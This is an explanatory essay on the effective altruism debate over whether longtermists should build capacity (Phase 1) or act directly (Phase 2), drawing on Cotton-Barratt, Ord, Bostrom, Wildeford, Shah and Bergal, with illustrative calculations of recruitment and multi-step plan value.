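# Phase 1 and Phase 2 work in effective altruism: building capacity or acting directly

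## What Phase 1 and Phase 2 mean

Phase 1 and Phase 2 are two kinds of work that longtermists in the effective altruism movement do. Phase 1 work acquires money, people, influence or knowledge for the longtermist community to use later. Phase 2 work spends those resources to change the world outside the community. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, drew the distinction in April 2022 and argued that too little longtermist work was Phase 2. The distinction raises the questions of how a fairly small community with a very distant goal should divide its effort between preparing and acting, and whether anyone can clearly tell the two apart.

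*Frequent questions & honest objections* describes effective altruism as a project that "aims to find the best ways to help others", using evidence and careful reasoning, and then to act on the findings. It is partly a research field and partly a practical movement. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea, and *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, says it has tens of thousands of followers in more than 70 countries. They look for problems that are large, neglected and open to progress, which has led them to causes as different as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and advanced AI. Much of the motivation comes from comparing costs. Governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets in the poorest countries can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, according to GiveWell, an organisation that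 researches health and development charities.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the philosopher Will MacAskill said the core of the case is that future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive today can make a difference to the world they will live in. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so if humans last that long, most of their history is still to come. In practice, longtermists put much of their effort into reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently cuts off humanity's potential. AI and engineered pandemics are among their main concerns. Some effective altruists are not longtermists, including many of those who pay for bednets.

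### The two phases and the test between them

A community that wants to influence the far future has to acquire resources and work out what to do with them before it can use them well. Cotton-Barratt put both tasks in Phase 1, so it includes very different activities. A student who runs an introductory discussion group is doing Phase 1 work, and so is a philosopher who writes about which risks longtermists should tackle first. In both cases the world benefits only if other members of the community later make use of the new recruit or argument.

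In Phase 2, the community uses up what it has gathered: money, working hours, and sometimes goodwill with people in power. Despite the word "phase", the definitions don't require Phase 1 to finish before Phase 2 begins. A community will be doing some of each at any moment, and the practical dispute is over how much of each to do.

Cotton-Barratt's test for sorting activities asks whether an activity's effects would still be good for the world if, once it was finished, the whole community disappeared, including its organisations, funders and members. If something useful would remain in other people's hands, the work is Phase 2. If the benefit would disappear with the community, it is Phase 1. The test measures how much the benefit depends on the community, which is easy to mistake for how much the activity is worth. A recruiter who brings in ten capable people may do far more good than someone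 who writes a mediocre policy brief, but the recruiting still fails the test because its benefits come later and depend on those ten people staying to do the work.

Cotton-Barratt also named a Phase 1.5, which consists of developing concrete plans for Phase 2 work and debating their merits. On a strict reading, the test puts planning in Phase 1, because a plan changes nothing until someone carries it out. Still, someone who has worked out a specific proposal and defended it against objections is much closer to acting than someone who is recruiting people for a retreat. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* complains that a leading longtermist grantmaker almost never funded new projects aimed at influencing public policy, then gives a long list of longtermist policy projects that its author thought deserved money. The list is a clear example of Phase 1.5 because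 it puts specific projects before people who might fund them.

Plans have different audiences, though. People in the movement also helped create the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a comprehensive policy proposal for preventing the next pandemic. A government could adopt it even if no effective altruists were left to argue for it, so it is closer to Phase 2 than a list for longtermist donors is.

Cotton-Barratt was speaking only of longtermist effective altruism, so a shortage of Phase 2 work there, if there is one, would not mean a shortage in the movement as a whole. Work that passes his test is easy to find elsewhere in the movement. More than 150,000 donors have used GiveWell's research to give over $2 billion to the charities it recommends. One of those charities, the Against Malaria Foundation, has distributed more than 500 million bednets, which keep mosquitoes away from sleeping children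 whatever happens to the people who paid for them. The Open Wing Alliance, an animal-welfare campaign that received significant funding from effective altruist donors, has won over 2,500 commitments from companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

### Easy cases and a grey area

Campus recruitment is Phase 1. University groups introduce students to the ideas, run retreats and point the keenest members towards careers. Recruiters count on the community to give new recruits organisations to join and colleagues to learn from, though some recruits might do good without it. This kind of work seems common. *Are too many young, highly engaged longtermist EAs doing movement-building?* reports one college-aged organiser's estimate that about half of her highly engaged longtermist friends of her own age were working on movement building. The estimate is anecdotal, and she thought it was probably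 too high because organisers tend to know other organisers. Another remark in the same discussion suggests that the share might be large among students because someone in a random city, without skills yet, has few good ways to work on the problems directly but has a campus group nearby.

Fundraising is also Phase 1 work. Suppose someone persuades a wealthy donor to commit money to the Long-Term Future Fund, the grantmaker in the complaint above. If the community then disappears, the money remains but nobody is left to choose the grants. The money might eventually have paid for Phase 2 work, but the test would apply to that work separately.

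Research meant to guide later longtermist work is also Phase 1, however good it is, because the label depends on the research's intended use. For example, a report that compares AI with engineered pandemics to help longtermist funders decide where to give would have no purpose without those funders. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which ran from 2018 to 2025, studied how key decision-makers can identify the world's most pressing problems. It published over a hundred papers and helped inspire related research at Harvard, Princeton and other universities. To the extent that academics with no stake in the movement now use that work, it would remain useful if the community disappeared, unlike an internal memo for funders.

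Cotton-Barratt's example of Phase 2 work is a textbook on AI alignment that outsiders would find useful. AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that AI systems continue to further human values even as they equal or surpass human abilities. *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand researchers on the problem, compared with hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of people working to make AI more powerful. Nearly everyone who could use such a textbook is therefore outside the community, which is one reason the example works well. A graduate student in machine learning who had never heard of effective altruism could find the textbook in a library, learn what the open problems are and start working on one, but the same material would not help that student if it were in a reading list for longtermist interns.

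Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that spreading concern for existential risk through society is a grey area between Phase 1 and Phase 2. One example is the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the case for the importance of AI alignment to a general audience. It became a *New York Times* best-seller and helped prepare the way for a wave of mainstream books, reporting and documentaries on catastrophic AI risk. A civil servant who has read the book can act on that concern without the community's help. But concern achieves nothing until somebody acts, and some readers act by joining the longtermists, in which case the book has worked as recruitment. Measuring how much each kind of reader contributes to the book's effect would take evidence about what readers did afterwards.

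### Meta work, Phase 1 and giving later

Well before 2022, effective altruists were having a similar argument about what they called meta work. Meta work promotes effective altruism or supports those who practise it, while direct work tackles a problem itself. *Thoughts on the meta trap* gives the example of the Chapters team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. The team helped and coordinated local groups, which spread ideas that encouraged larger donations and better career choices, which were in turn supposed to help people. *EA risks falling into a meta trap* follows a similar chain, in which a staff member recruits volunteer mentors for a growing network of college groups, until the work is five steps removed from any impact. A break at any step can waste the steps before it. The groups may start up but persuade too few people to donate,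 or the mentors may turn out worse than the staff member would have been by advising the groups full-time. The author considered such a chain risky but did not conclude that it was a bad bet.

Phase 1 work overlaps heavily with meta work, and campus recruitment is both, but the two categories are defined differently. Work is meta if its subject is the movement itself, while its phase depends on who has to use the result. For example, when the Long-Term Future Fund replied to the complaint about its grants, one of its staff distinguished research on policy from projects that involve interacting with policymakers. She wrote that the fund regularly paid for such research but set a much higher bar for interaction with policymakers, and she could recall only three grants of the second kind in the previous year. Both kinds count as direct work under the older classification, because their subject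 is policy. Under Cotton-Barratt's test, a study of AI policy that only other longtermist researchers will read is Phase 1, and a briefing that changes what a ministry does is Phase 2.

Donors must also decide whether to give now or to invest the money and give a larger sum later. This decision is separate from the choice between phases, though the two are easy to confuse because saving is one way of acquiring resources. A donor who pays this month for a new campus group, for example, is giving now to Phase 1. Timing is also separate from the meta question, since someone who invests for twenty years and then pays for vaccine research has given late to direct work.

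These labels fit individual activities and their effects better than they fit people. The organiser whose estimate appears above had friends who trained in AI safety research during their holidays and ran university groups during term. Running an AI safety bootcamp can also teach the person running it about the subject, so a single week's work can both recruit other people and prepare that person for research.

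### The positions and the questions that divide them

Those who favour building capacity first think that more people, money and knowledge now will allow more and better direct work later. Cotton-Barratt and those who agree with him think longtermists already focus too much on preparation and should do more direct work now. A third group doubts the distinction itself, because they think it misdescribes much of the work and so gives poor guidance on what to do next.

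Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is whether longtermists can observe the results of their work soon enough to correct it. *Ways in which EA could fail* includes the danger that the movement prepares for future success without learning from the real world whether it is preparing in the right ways. The second is whether capacity building turns recruits and money into useful work that would not have happened otherwise. The third is how much time remains before transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, and so how long any investment in capacity has to pay off.

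## The case for building capacity first

The case for building capacity first is older than the terms Phase 1 and Phase 2. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that an hour of work on a risk may be worth far more in one decade than in another, and that the best decade depends on the kind of work. He described five effects that change this value. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth are reasons to start early, though on different things.

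### Five effects on the value of an hour

Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" to mean that the further off a threat is, the less we know about how to deal with it. He imagined a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It may later turn out that another risk was more pressing, or that a different part of the AI problem mattered more. Perhaps regulation would have helped more than technical work, or mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. She could not have known any of this at the start, but she could have waited until the answers were clearer.

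The example contains more than one reason to wait. If other researchers would have done the work anyway, her doing it had no counterfactual effect, meaning it did not change what happened. That would be true even if she had known exactly which risk mattered most. Ord also mentioned that later researchers may have better tools, which again has little to do with foresight. Someone who is confident about which problem to work on therefore still has to consider whether the work would be easier later, or would happen without them.

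Course setting means finding out that a community is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. The earlier this happens, the less effort goes to waste. Ord's example was a movement that builds up specialists in one existential risk when it should be developing more general abilities. Each new group of specialists makes that mistake harder to correct. He counted his own essay as course setting.

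Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do. Someone who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than someone who takes it at 50. Ord counted only gains that need little upkeep, including education, political influence and better time management. For organisations, he thought it especially important to reduce the risk of collapse.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation doubles in two or three decades. A movement can grow faster, because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought a movement could grow by double-digit percentages each year until it had reached the people most likely to join, and that an extra hour spent early on building it could well produce a hundred hours later. For one hour to become a hundred, growth would have to continue at about 20% a year for 25 years, or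 about 14% a year for 35 years. At 10% a year, it would take about 48 years.

A movement's growth eventually levels off. If it will stop at 10,000 members whatever anyone does, early recruiting gets it there sooner, and the benefit is the extra years at full size. That benefit may still be large, but it no longer compounds. Ord suggested treating such cases as self-improvement, like an organisation learning to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000. He also warned that rapid growth could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse.

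Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. In some research, each result similarly depends on the one before, so adding people at the end does little to speed it up. If avoiding a risk takes many such steps, the work needs to start early. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business ran over a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the danger of starting on the wrong problem.

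### General resources early, specialised work late

Serial depth is the only one of these effects that directly favours early research on the risk itself. Course setting, self-improvement and growth mostly favour work that makes the community larger, more capable or better directed, which would count as Phase 1 under Cotton-Barratt's test.

Nearsightedness also does less damage to work that builds general resources, such as money, political influence, advocates and earning power. These keep much of their value when plans change, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. Research on one specific danger is harder to redirect.

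Uncertainty about which skills will be needed can favour waiting. Suppose a threat will call for one of two responses, each equally likely, and nobody will know which for ten years. A specialist who trains now in one response does 10 units of good if it is the right one and none otherwise, so she does 5 on average. A generalist waits for the answer and then trains. If starting late reduces the good she does by a fifth, she does 8 units in either case. She does more good on average than the specialist as long as the delay reduces her impact by less than half. But if the answer doesn't arrive in time and she has to guess, she does only 4 units on average.

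Ord concluded that general resources, course setting, self-improvement and growth should come comparatively early, and direct work on specific risks comparatively late, with enough time left for any steps that have to happen in order. He was considering how a whole community should spread its labour over several decades, so different people could still do different kinds of work at the same time. He recommended more capacity building and course setting over the next decade and a greater focus on specific research after that. Career advice might therefore favour movement building at first, then flexible resources such as money, and eventually specialist technical work. For this schedule, he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, an estimate he took from expert forecasts of the time.

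Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He offered no measurements or model to support these rough estimates, and he did not specify the baseline for the tenfold figure. If he was comparing growth work with later research, the two figures together imply that an hour of growth work in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research that year. Much of the case for delay would survive even if the true ratio were five.

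Ord made exceptions for some early research, which he valued for its effect on later work. A community may need it to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts deserve attention. Early research can also make a subject academically respectable enough to attract far more researchers later. Ord also thought that a movement which stayed abstract for long would struggle to raise money or keep its members.

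### When nobody knows which goals are good

Ord's schedule depends on how hard it is to know what to do. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Nick Bostrom (2014) gave examples of how hard this can be. He used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than just adjust it.

One of Bostrom's examples was whether to fund nanotechnology. It could improve medicine and clean energy, so it seems worth funding. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason to stop. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it, so perhaps funding it is safer. Yet the responsible countries are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. However, serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way,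 and a project that starts earlier will take longer, so starting now might give the world more time to prepare. After these four reversals, Bostrom made two more and saw no clear reason to think he had reached the end.

Someone who commits to a specific goal at one step of this argument may find at the next step that it does harm. As one partial remedy, Bostrom suggested improving civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely on such questions rather than pursuing very specific goals. He thought something in this direction was "robustly desirable", meaning good across a wide range of circumstances, but admitted that a new crucial consideration could prove him wrong. In the same talk, he said faster growth of the effective altruism movement also looked robustly good.

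Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in the final chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, he wanted people to prioritize time-sensitive problems and projects that would do good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and where extra effort would make a large difference. He thought strategic analysis, chiefly the search for crucial considerations, and capacity building met these conditions best. Capacity building meant assembling capable people who take the future seriously and can respond to new information, including a network of well-informed donors. Bostrom thought early gains in both areas could compound, and he was willing to give up some short-term technical progress to recruit people who genuinely cared about safety. He also listed technical AI safety research among other projects that might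 be cost-effective.

The talk and the book are about different kinds of capacity. Building a network of longtermist donors is Phase 1 work, but making civilisation better at deliberating would be Phase 2 work, because the improvement would last even without effective altruists. The chapter on donors and recruits therefore supports putting Phase 1 first much more directly than the remark about civilisation does.

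Comments on *Superintelligence 29* questioned whether robustness deserves special weight. If the aim is to do as much good as possible on average, a project that might fail badly can be better than a safe one. One commenter thought that Bostrom's preference for robust projects resembled a general dislike of uncertainty. A better reason for it could be that people overestimate the benefits of their plans and underestimate the harms, and so tend to overrate risky projects, but the commenter noted that Bostrom had not made that argument. The case for flexible capacity does not depend on that argument. The generalist in the earlier example does more good on average than the specialist because she can use information that arrives after the specialist has committed herself.

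In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser gave a discouraging account of whether such information arrives in practice. He led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of longtermist work. AI governance concerns the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Muehlhauser was looking for intermediate goals, which people could pursue now to clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He did think a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, including particular lines of research on AI alignment.

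Muehlhauser therefore advised many longtermists to prepare for decisions that might come later. They could spend years building skills and credibility, ideally in positions that might one day let them influence governments or leading AI companies. They could also help increase the number of longtermists with useful skills for AI governance. He was more cautious about recommending research into which goals to pursue, because he and several others had tried it for years without making the choice much clearer. The slow progress he described is a problem for the argument for waiting, because the generalist's advantage disappears if nobody works out what she should do.

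One reader of his post disagreed and thought that almost nobody had tried basic steps, such as listing plausible goals or working through possible futures. Others soon did some of this. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was an explicit attempt to improve the situation. In October and November 2022, the research organisation asked 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and 107 replied. In a later update, Open Philanthropy published 12 ideas for US policy goals that the author tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome.

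The shortage of plausible goals therefore seems to have eased, which weakens one reason for putting capacity first. The cause is less clear. The work on goals may have helped, or advances in AI may have made the goals easier to identify, as Ord's idea of nearsightedness would predict.

### The multiplier argument

Another argument for capacity building, the multiplier argument, is that bringing another person into direct work achieves more than doing the work oneself. This would apply even if everyone already knew what to do. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) compares spending a small amount of time on direct work with spending it persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, the persuader has almost doubled what their own working life would achieve.

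Bergal calls this the naive version. Whether it succeeds depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. She thinks recruitment is much easier than one might expect, based mainly on surveys in which people working on catastrophic risks said what had influenced their careers.

A worked example makes the argument easier to check. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any survey. Suppose someone spends one year of a career on recruiting, which gives a 20% chance of gaining a person who would not otherwise have entered the field. A full career is 30 years. Some recruits leave, so on average the field keeps 60% of that career. The expected gain is then:

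chance of success × length of career × share retained = 0.20 × 30 × 0.60 = 3.6 years

The recruiter gives up one year of direct work and gains an average of 3.6 years. Recruiting breaks even when the chance of success is 1 ÷ (30 × 0.60), or about 5.6%, which is one recruit for every 18 years spent recruiting. A recruiter could therefore be far less successful than the example assumes and still do more good than by working directly.

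The calculation treats a year of the recruit's work as equal in value to a year of the recruiter's. The gain falls from 3.6 years to 1.8 if the recruit achieves only half as much, or if the recruit is just as capable but gives up other work that was half as valuable. If both are true, the gain is zero, because the recruit's new job does only as much good as the old one. The salaries and mentors' time needed to train the recruit would also have to be subtracted.

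One reader of Bergal's post raised the problem of what recruits give up, asking why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, should move into AI safety. Another replied that two doctors had moved from public health and now do what he considered exceptional work on AI risk, though he agreed that not everyone should switch. These two cases show that such a move can work, but not how often it does or what public health lost.

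A community also cannot recruit forever. Ord's rapid growth relies on recruits who recruit others, but if everyone did only that, no direct work would get done. With the example's chance of success and retention rate, a year of recruiting breaks even when the recruit has about 8.3 years of possible work ahead, since 0.20 × 8.3 × 0.60 is roughly 1. With less time, the recruiter would do better to work on the problem directly. The multiplier argument therefore supports the same order as Ord's essay, recruiting first and direct work later, with the time to switch depending on the deadline. When a commenter asked about short AI timelines, Bergal replied that many people she had seen began useful work within a year of becoming involved. This shortens the delay, but the deadline still limits how many years a recruit can work.

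Bergal also thinks that many of the people whom organisations such as METR, RAND and Redwood Research are only just hiring for technical or policy work could found or help to lead capacity-building organisations, and would have more impact there. She has no rigorous method for comparing the impact of the two kinds of work. She works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave away over $150 million in 2025, so she knows these programmes well but is judging a kind of work that her own team funds. When she put the claim to Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, he said that people able to do this should strongly consider it, but that he did not know how many were able.

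One commenter on Bergal's post expected donors connected with Anthropic, an AI company, to make much more funding available for AI safety soon. People and projects worth funding would then be scarcer than money, and because they take time to develop, the commenter argued for starting early. This argument depends on the donations arriving, but if they do, a community with few experienced people might be unable to use the money well.

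Recruitment can also do harm. Bergal says capacity-building work might misrepresent important ideas to the public, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives. Her best guess is still that the overall effect of groups working on catastrophic risks has been very positive. The calculation above leaves out this harm because it counts a failed attempt as zero and every recruit as a gain. A fuller version would include the probability that a recruit does serious damage and an estimate of how much. Even a small probability could matter a great deal.

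### Research as a way to build capacity

The day after Ord posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter gave several reasons to do at least some direct work sooner. They argued that a movement needs something to be built around, and that interesting research would bring in better recruits than talk about research, which attracts people who like talking about it rather than people who want to do it. They also thought that concrete research teaches things no amount of theorising would. Software developers often try something small, see how it works and then decide what to do next, and a new field could learn in the same way.

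Ord's exceptions already allow for much of this. Research that attracts good people contributes to growth, and research that shows which questions are worth asking contributes to course setting. He can therefore accept both points and still hold that early research is valuable mainly for its effects on later work.

However, accepting them makes his practical advice less distinctive. If doing good research is the best way to attract good researchers, a community that puts growth first will have to do a lot of research, and from outside it may look much like one that puts direct work first. The remaining difference is which research they choose. Someone trying to build capacity would pick a project that trains newcomers or wins academic respect, even if its results do little to reduce the risk, while someone focused on direct work would pick the project that reduces the risk most, including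 one that only two experienced people could work on.

Neel Nanda's career, one of several that Bergal describes, fits the commenter's view. Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, previously spent a year on internships in AI safety, one of them at DeepMind. He did not think his research that year was particularly impactful, but it taught him real skills and made the career seem achievable. Bergal chose which careers to describe, so Nanda's experience shows that research can work as training, but not how common this is.

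Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that capacity building is underrated and complements direct work, and that people already doing direct work should spend more of their time on it. Shlegeris contrasted Redwood with MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, as two ways to get more technical safety research done. He thought it very unclear which had done better, though MATS looked at least competitive and had helped produce a great deal of research he was glad existed.

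The 2014 commenter made another point that Ord's exceptions do not cover. Capacity may disappear before anyone uses it, because a movement can disband and people can lose interest or decide to do something else. The 60% retention rate in the worked example accounts for people who leave one at a time. It is less accurate if a scandal or a loss of funding drives many away at once, since the community could lose its capacity just when it planned to start using it. Ord did count reducing the risk of collapse as a valuable kind of self-improvement, but a community that uses some of its resources along the way would also lose less in a collapse.

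The decade for which Ord recommended more emphasis on capacity has now passed. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett drew the forum's attention back to the essay and asked whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the previous ten years, at the expense of research. Of the three people who explained their answers in the comments, two leaned towards yes. One of these two thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, but was wary of criticising a decade that had been successful in many ways. Ord's more recent advice is less tied to a fixed order. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he favoured a balanced portfolio of approaches because it is so uncertain when transformative AI will arrive, and agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

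## The case for more direct work now

Ord's schedule works only if the community moves on to direct work in time. Some effective altruists have worried since at least 2015 that it might keep preparing instead. In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, Peter Wildeford (2015) described five ways meta work could go wrong. Wildeford, who then used the surname Hurford, supported meta work and aimed to give half of his donations to meta projects. He did not think the movement had fallen into the trap yet.

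### Five meta traps

Wildeford's first worry was that a meta project may achieve nothing because too many things have to go right. He compared this to a mistake people make about probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been politically active as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Similarly, a plan with many steps can sound convincing because each step makes sense, even though every added step makes success less likely.

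His example was the five-step plan to recruit mentors for student groups. Wildeford put no numbers on it. As an illustration, suppose each step has a 70% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168

The plan then has about a 17% chance of having any effect. To match a donation made straight to a charity, it must do about six times as much good when it works (1 ÷ 0.168). If each step has a 90% chance of success, the plan must do only 1.7 times as much good, but at 50% it must do 32 times as much.

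The plan can still be worthwhile despite its low chance of success. If it does twenty times as much good as a direct donation when it works, it does 3.4 times as much on average, even though it fails five times out of six. Wildeford's concern was that people add steps without checking whether each one is worth adding. A step with a 70% chance of success must multiply the final result by more than 1.4 to be worthwhile. The calculation also treats every step as a complete success or a complete failure, whereas a mediocre mentor might still help a little.

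Another danger was that meta work could become its own purpose. In college, Wildeford joked about a "Club Club" whose meetings would only be about recruiting and keeping members. A movement could end up like this if it taught each recruit that recruiting was the best thing to do. People can also support meta work to avoid deciding which cause matters most, and the movement then misses the research and debate that the decision would have prompted.

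Wildeford compared meta work to sharpening an axe before cutting down a tree. Someone with six hours might sensibly spend four sharpening, but not all six, and the movement does not know how many hours it has. He also argued that good work may attract more people than marketing does. GiveWell concentrated on research rather than outreach, and the research brought in many donors, including a large foundation. One commenter replied that this benefit probably shrinks quickly, because a movement needs only a few successes to point to.

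Wildeford wanted people to be more sceptical of a plan the further it was from direct impact, and he wanted more of them to have a substantial stake in direct work. He quoted a talk by Jeff Kaufman at EA Global, the movement's conference. Kaufman argued that a movement could not devote itself entirely to growth and then switch to helping people, because by then it would be built for growing. He tried to divide his own efforts equally between the two. His argument is a good reason to keep some direct work going throughout, but it doesn't show that the split should be equal. A movement that put a fifth of its effort into direct work might keep the necessary skills just as well, and Wildeford said he did not know whether half was the right share.

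### Was there too much meta work?

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the movement needed more meta work. In 2014, donors gave about $40 million based on GiveWell's recommendations, while meta activities cost only a couple of million. Meta work therefore made up less than 5% of the movement's resources, and Todd guessed that the right share was 10–20%. An equal split across the movement would have required a huge expansion of meta work. He thought people overestimated its share because those who most enjoy movement building are the ones who turn up to talk about it.

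Wildeford called the point about equal division a fair criticism. He had been advising readers of the Effective Altruism Forum rather than donors in general, and he thought those readers were unusually keen on meta work.

Todd's figures are good evidence against concluding from Wildeford's essay that the movement was already doing too much meta work. They don't address the traps themselves, because a five-step plan can fail in the same ways whether such plans take up 5% of the budget or 50%. Todd did not claim otherwise, since he thought people who worked on meta charities already knew the arguments.

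Rohin Shah, who ran a local group and helped coordinate others, combined the two views in 2016. In *Thoughts on the meta trap*, he wrote that most meta charities should get more money, but worried that donors might eventually give them too much. He thought the more likely problem was that these charities would achieve much less than they appeared to, not that they would lose all connection with direct work.

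Shah pointed out that a meta organisation often supports many projects at once, so they are unlikely to all fail. Suppose that in the 70% example, the first two steps are shared and the other three happen separately in ten student groups. The chance that at least one group achieves something rises from 17% to about 48%. But the average result per group is unchanged, so the plan still needs a multiplier of about six to break even.

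Mistakes can also build up along a chain of organisations. If five organisations each overestimate their own effect by 20%, an estimate that combines all five will be about 2.5 times too high. Badly chosen targets could have a similar effect. Shah imagined a team that wants large local groups and so counts vaguely interested students as members, and a group that wants donation pledges and so uses free food and social pressure to get them. The students then drop out soon afterwards.

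Shah worried most about the difference between the average return on spending and the return on an extra dollar. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, estimated that it raised $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. These figures were averages over all its activities, but an extra dollar would typically pay for the least effective one. Shah would not have been surprised if that dollar raised less than a dollar on the pessimistic assumptions. He later accepted that returns might rise as an organisation grew.

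Several organisations can also claim the same success. In Shah's made-up example, five organisations each spend $1,000 on influencing Alice, who then does an extra $2,000 worth of good. If all five were necessary to persuade her, each can correctly say that it doubled its money, even though together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good.

Todd asked for detailed evidence that any of this was happening. Shah's most concrete example was an effort to start new local groups, which an evaluation had valued at $187 to $1,270 per hour of staff time. The evaluation left out the time of the people who started the groups, which Shah put at about 20 hours per group. After counting those hours and allowing for what he saw as optimism about the groups' survival, he valued the project at about $200 an hour, near the bottom of the original range. He still thought it had been worthwhile, but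 much less exciting than it first looked.

Looking back in 2021, Shah said the biggest weakness of his essay was that it did not show any of the traps occurring in practice. But he thought the criticism about uncounted time had grown stronger. People trying to bring more researchers into AI safety often asked him for an hour or two, and he doubted that anyone included these hours in their cost estimates.

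### The inaction trap

In *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, Cotton-Barratt raised a related worry about longtermists, an "inaction trap" in which a community prepares but does not act. A community can be in this trap while doing plenty of direct work in the older sense, such as research on AI, if the results are useful only to later researchers in the same community. When he first drafted the post, Cotton-Barratt guessed that less than 5% of longtermist effort was Phase 2. Six months later he preferred to say less than 10%, a share he still thought too low. A commenter asked where such estimates came from, and the main support in the discussion was a rough count of one funder's recent grants.

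Cotton-Barratt's figure looks like the reverse of Todd's finding that less than 5% of resources went to meta work. Both could be right, because Todd's total included tens of millions of dollars for charities that fight poverty and disease, while Cotton-Barratt counted only longtermist work.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord that Phase 1 should mostly come first, but gave several reasons to do some Phase 2 work alongside it. Direct work keeps preparation aimed at what the community will need. Organisations and careers cannot change direction instantly, a point close to Kaufman's. Some people join a movement because they have seen it succeed at something. Cotton-Barratt also thought that Phase 2 work usually brings better feedback, and that a community unsure of its deadline should spread its work over time, since some of the best opportunities may be available only early.

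These reasons call for different amounts of direct work. A few visible successes might be enough to attract recruits. Changing direction quickly would take more, because the community would need people who already did direct work for a living. Cotton-Barratt did not say what the ideal share was. He thought longtermists were right to put far more into Phase 1 than people in many other fields would, but that they were "noticeably above the optimum". When a commenter suggested recruiting researchers away from work that makes AI more capable, he answered that this was also Phase 1, and added that most people doing Phase 1 work should stay in it.

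AI alignment research was a difficulty for Cotton-Barratt's argument. He classed almost all of it as Phase 1, because in the near future it mainly helps other alignment researchers decide what to investigate. If alignment research is the most important work, a community that spends most of its time on Phase 1 might have its priorities right. Cotton-Barratt replied that many people are not suited to alignment research and could do other useful things. He also thought that alignment researchers would waste less effort if they asked more often how their results would eventually help.

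One commenter, who organised a student group, was not persuaded. They had seen no direct project on alignment that looked better than training more people to work on it, and they thought acting early carried a high risk of accidental harm. A specific plan that improved the odds of a good future would have changed their mind. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the community was mostly not ready for Phase 2 work on AI. He wanted more planning, and some direct work on other things that affect how well the arrival of advanced AI goes.

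### Planning and doing depend on each other

Cotton-Barratt's post partly anticipated the student organiser's objection. He argued that planning and carrying out plans are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Nobody wants to carry out bad ideas, and there is little point in improving ideas that nobody will carry out. If a community has too little of both, working on either can look like a poor use of the next person's time.

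Everyone can make a sensible individual choice and the community can still end up doing too much recruitment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the good a community does equals the quality of its plans multiplied by the number of teams able to carry them out, and both start at 1. Doubling the quality of the plans raises the total from 1 to 2, a gain of 1, and so does adding a second team. If the same effort put into recruitment would gain 1.2, anyone choosing alone will recruit. But if one person improves the plans while another adds a team, the total rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, while two recruiters gain only 2.4.

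The numbers would change if recruitment were worth more, so the argument shows only that the problem is possible. It suggests that a funder could address the problem by paying at the same time for plans and for people to carry them out. It also means that a lack of good direct projects is weak evidence against direct work, because a community that had neglected both planning and doing would lack them too. Cotton-Barratt thought planning deserved a good fraction of the community's best researchers. He already saw some improvement, including a post on concrete biosecurity projects and a competition for project ideas.

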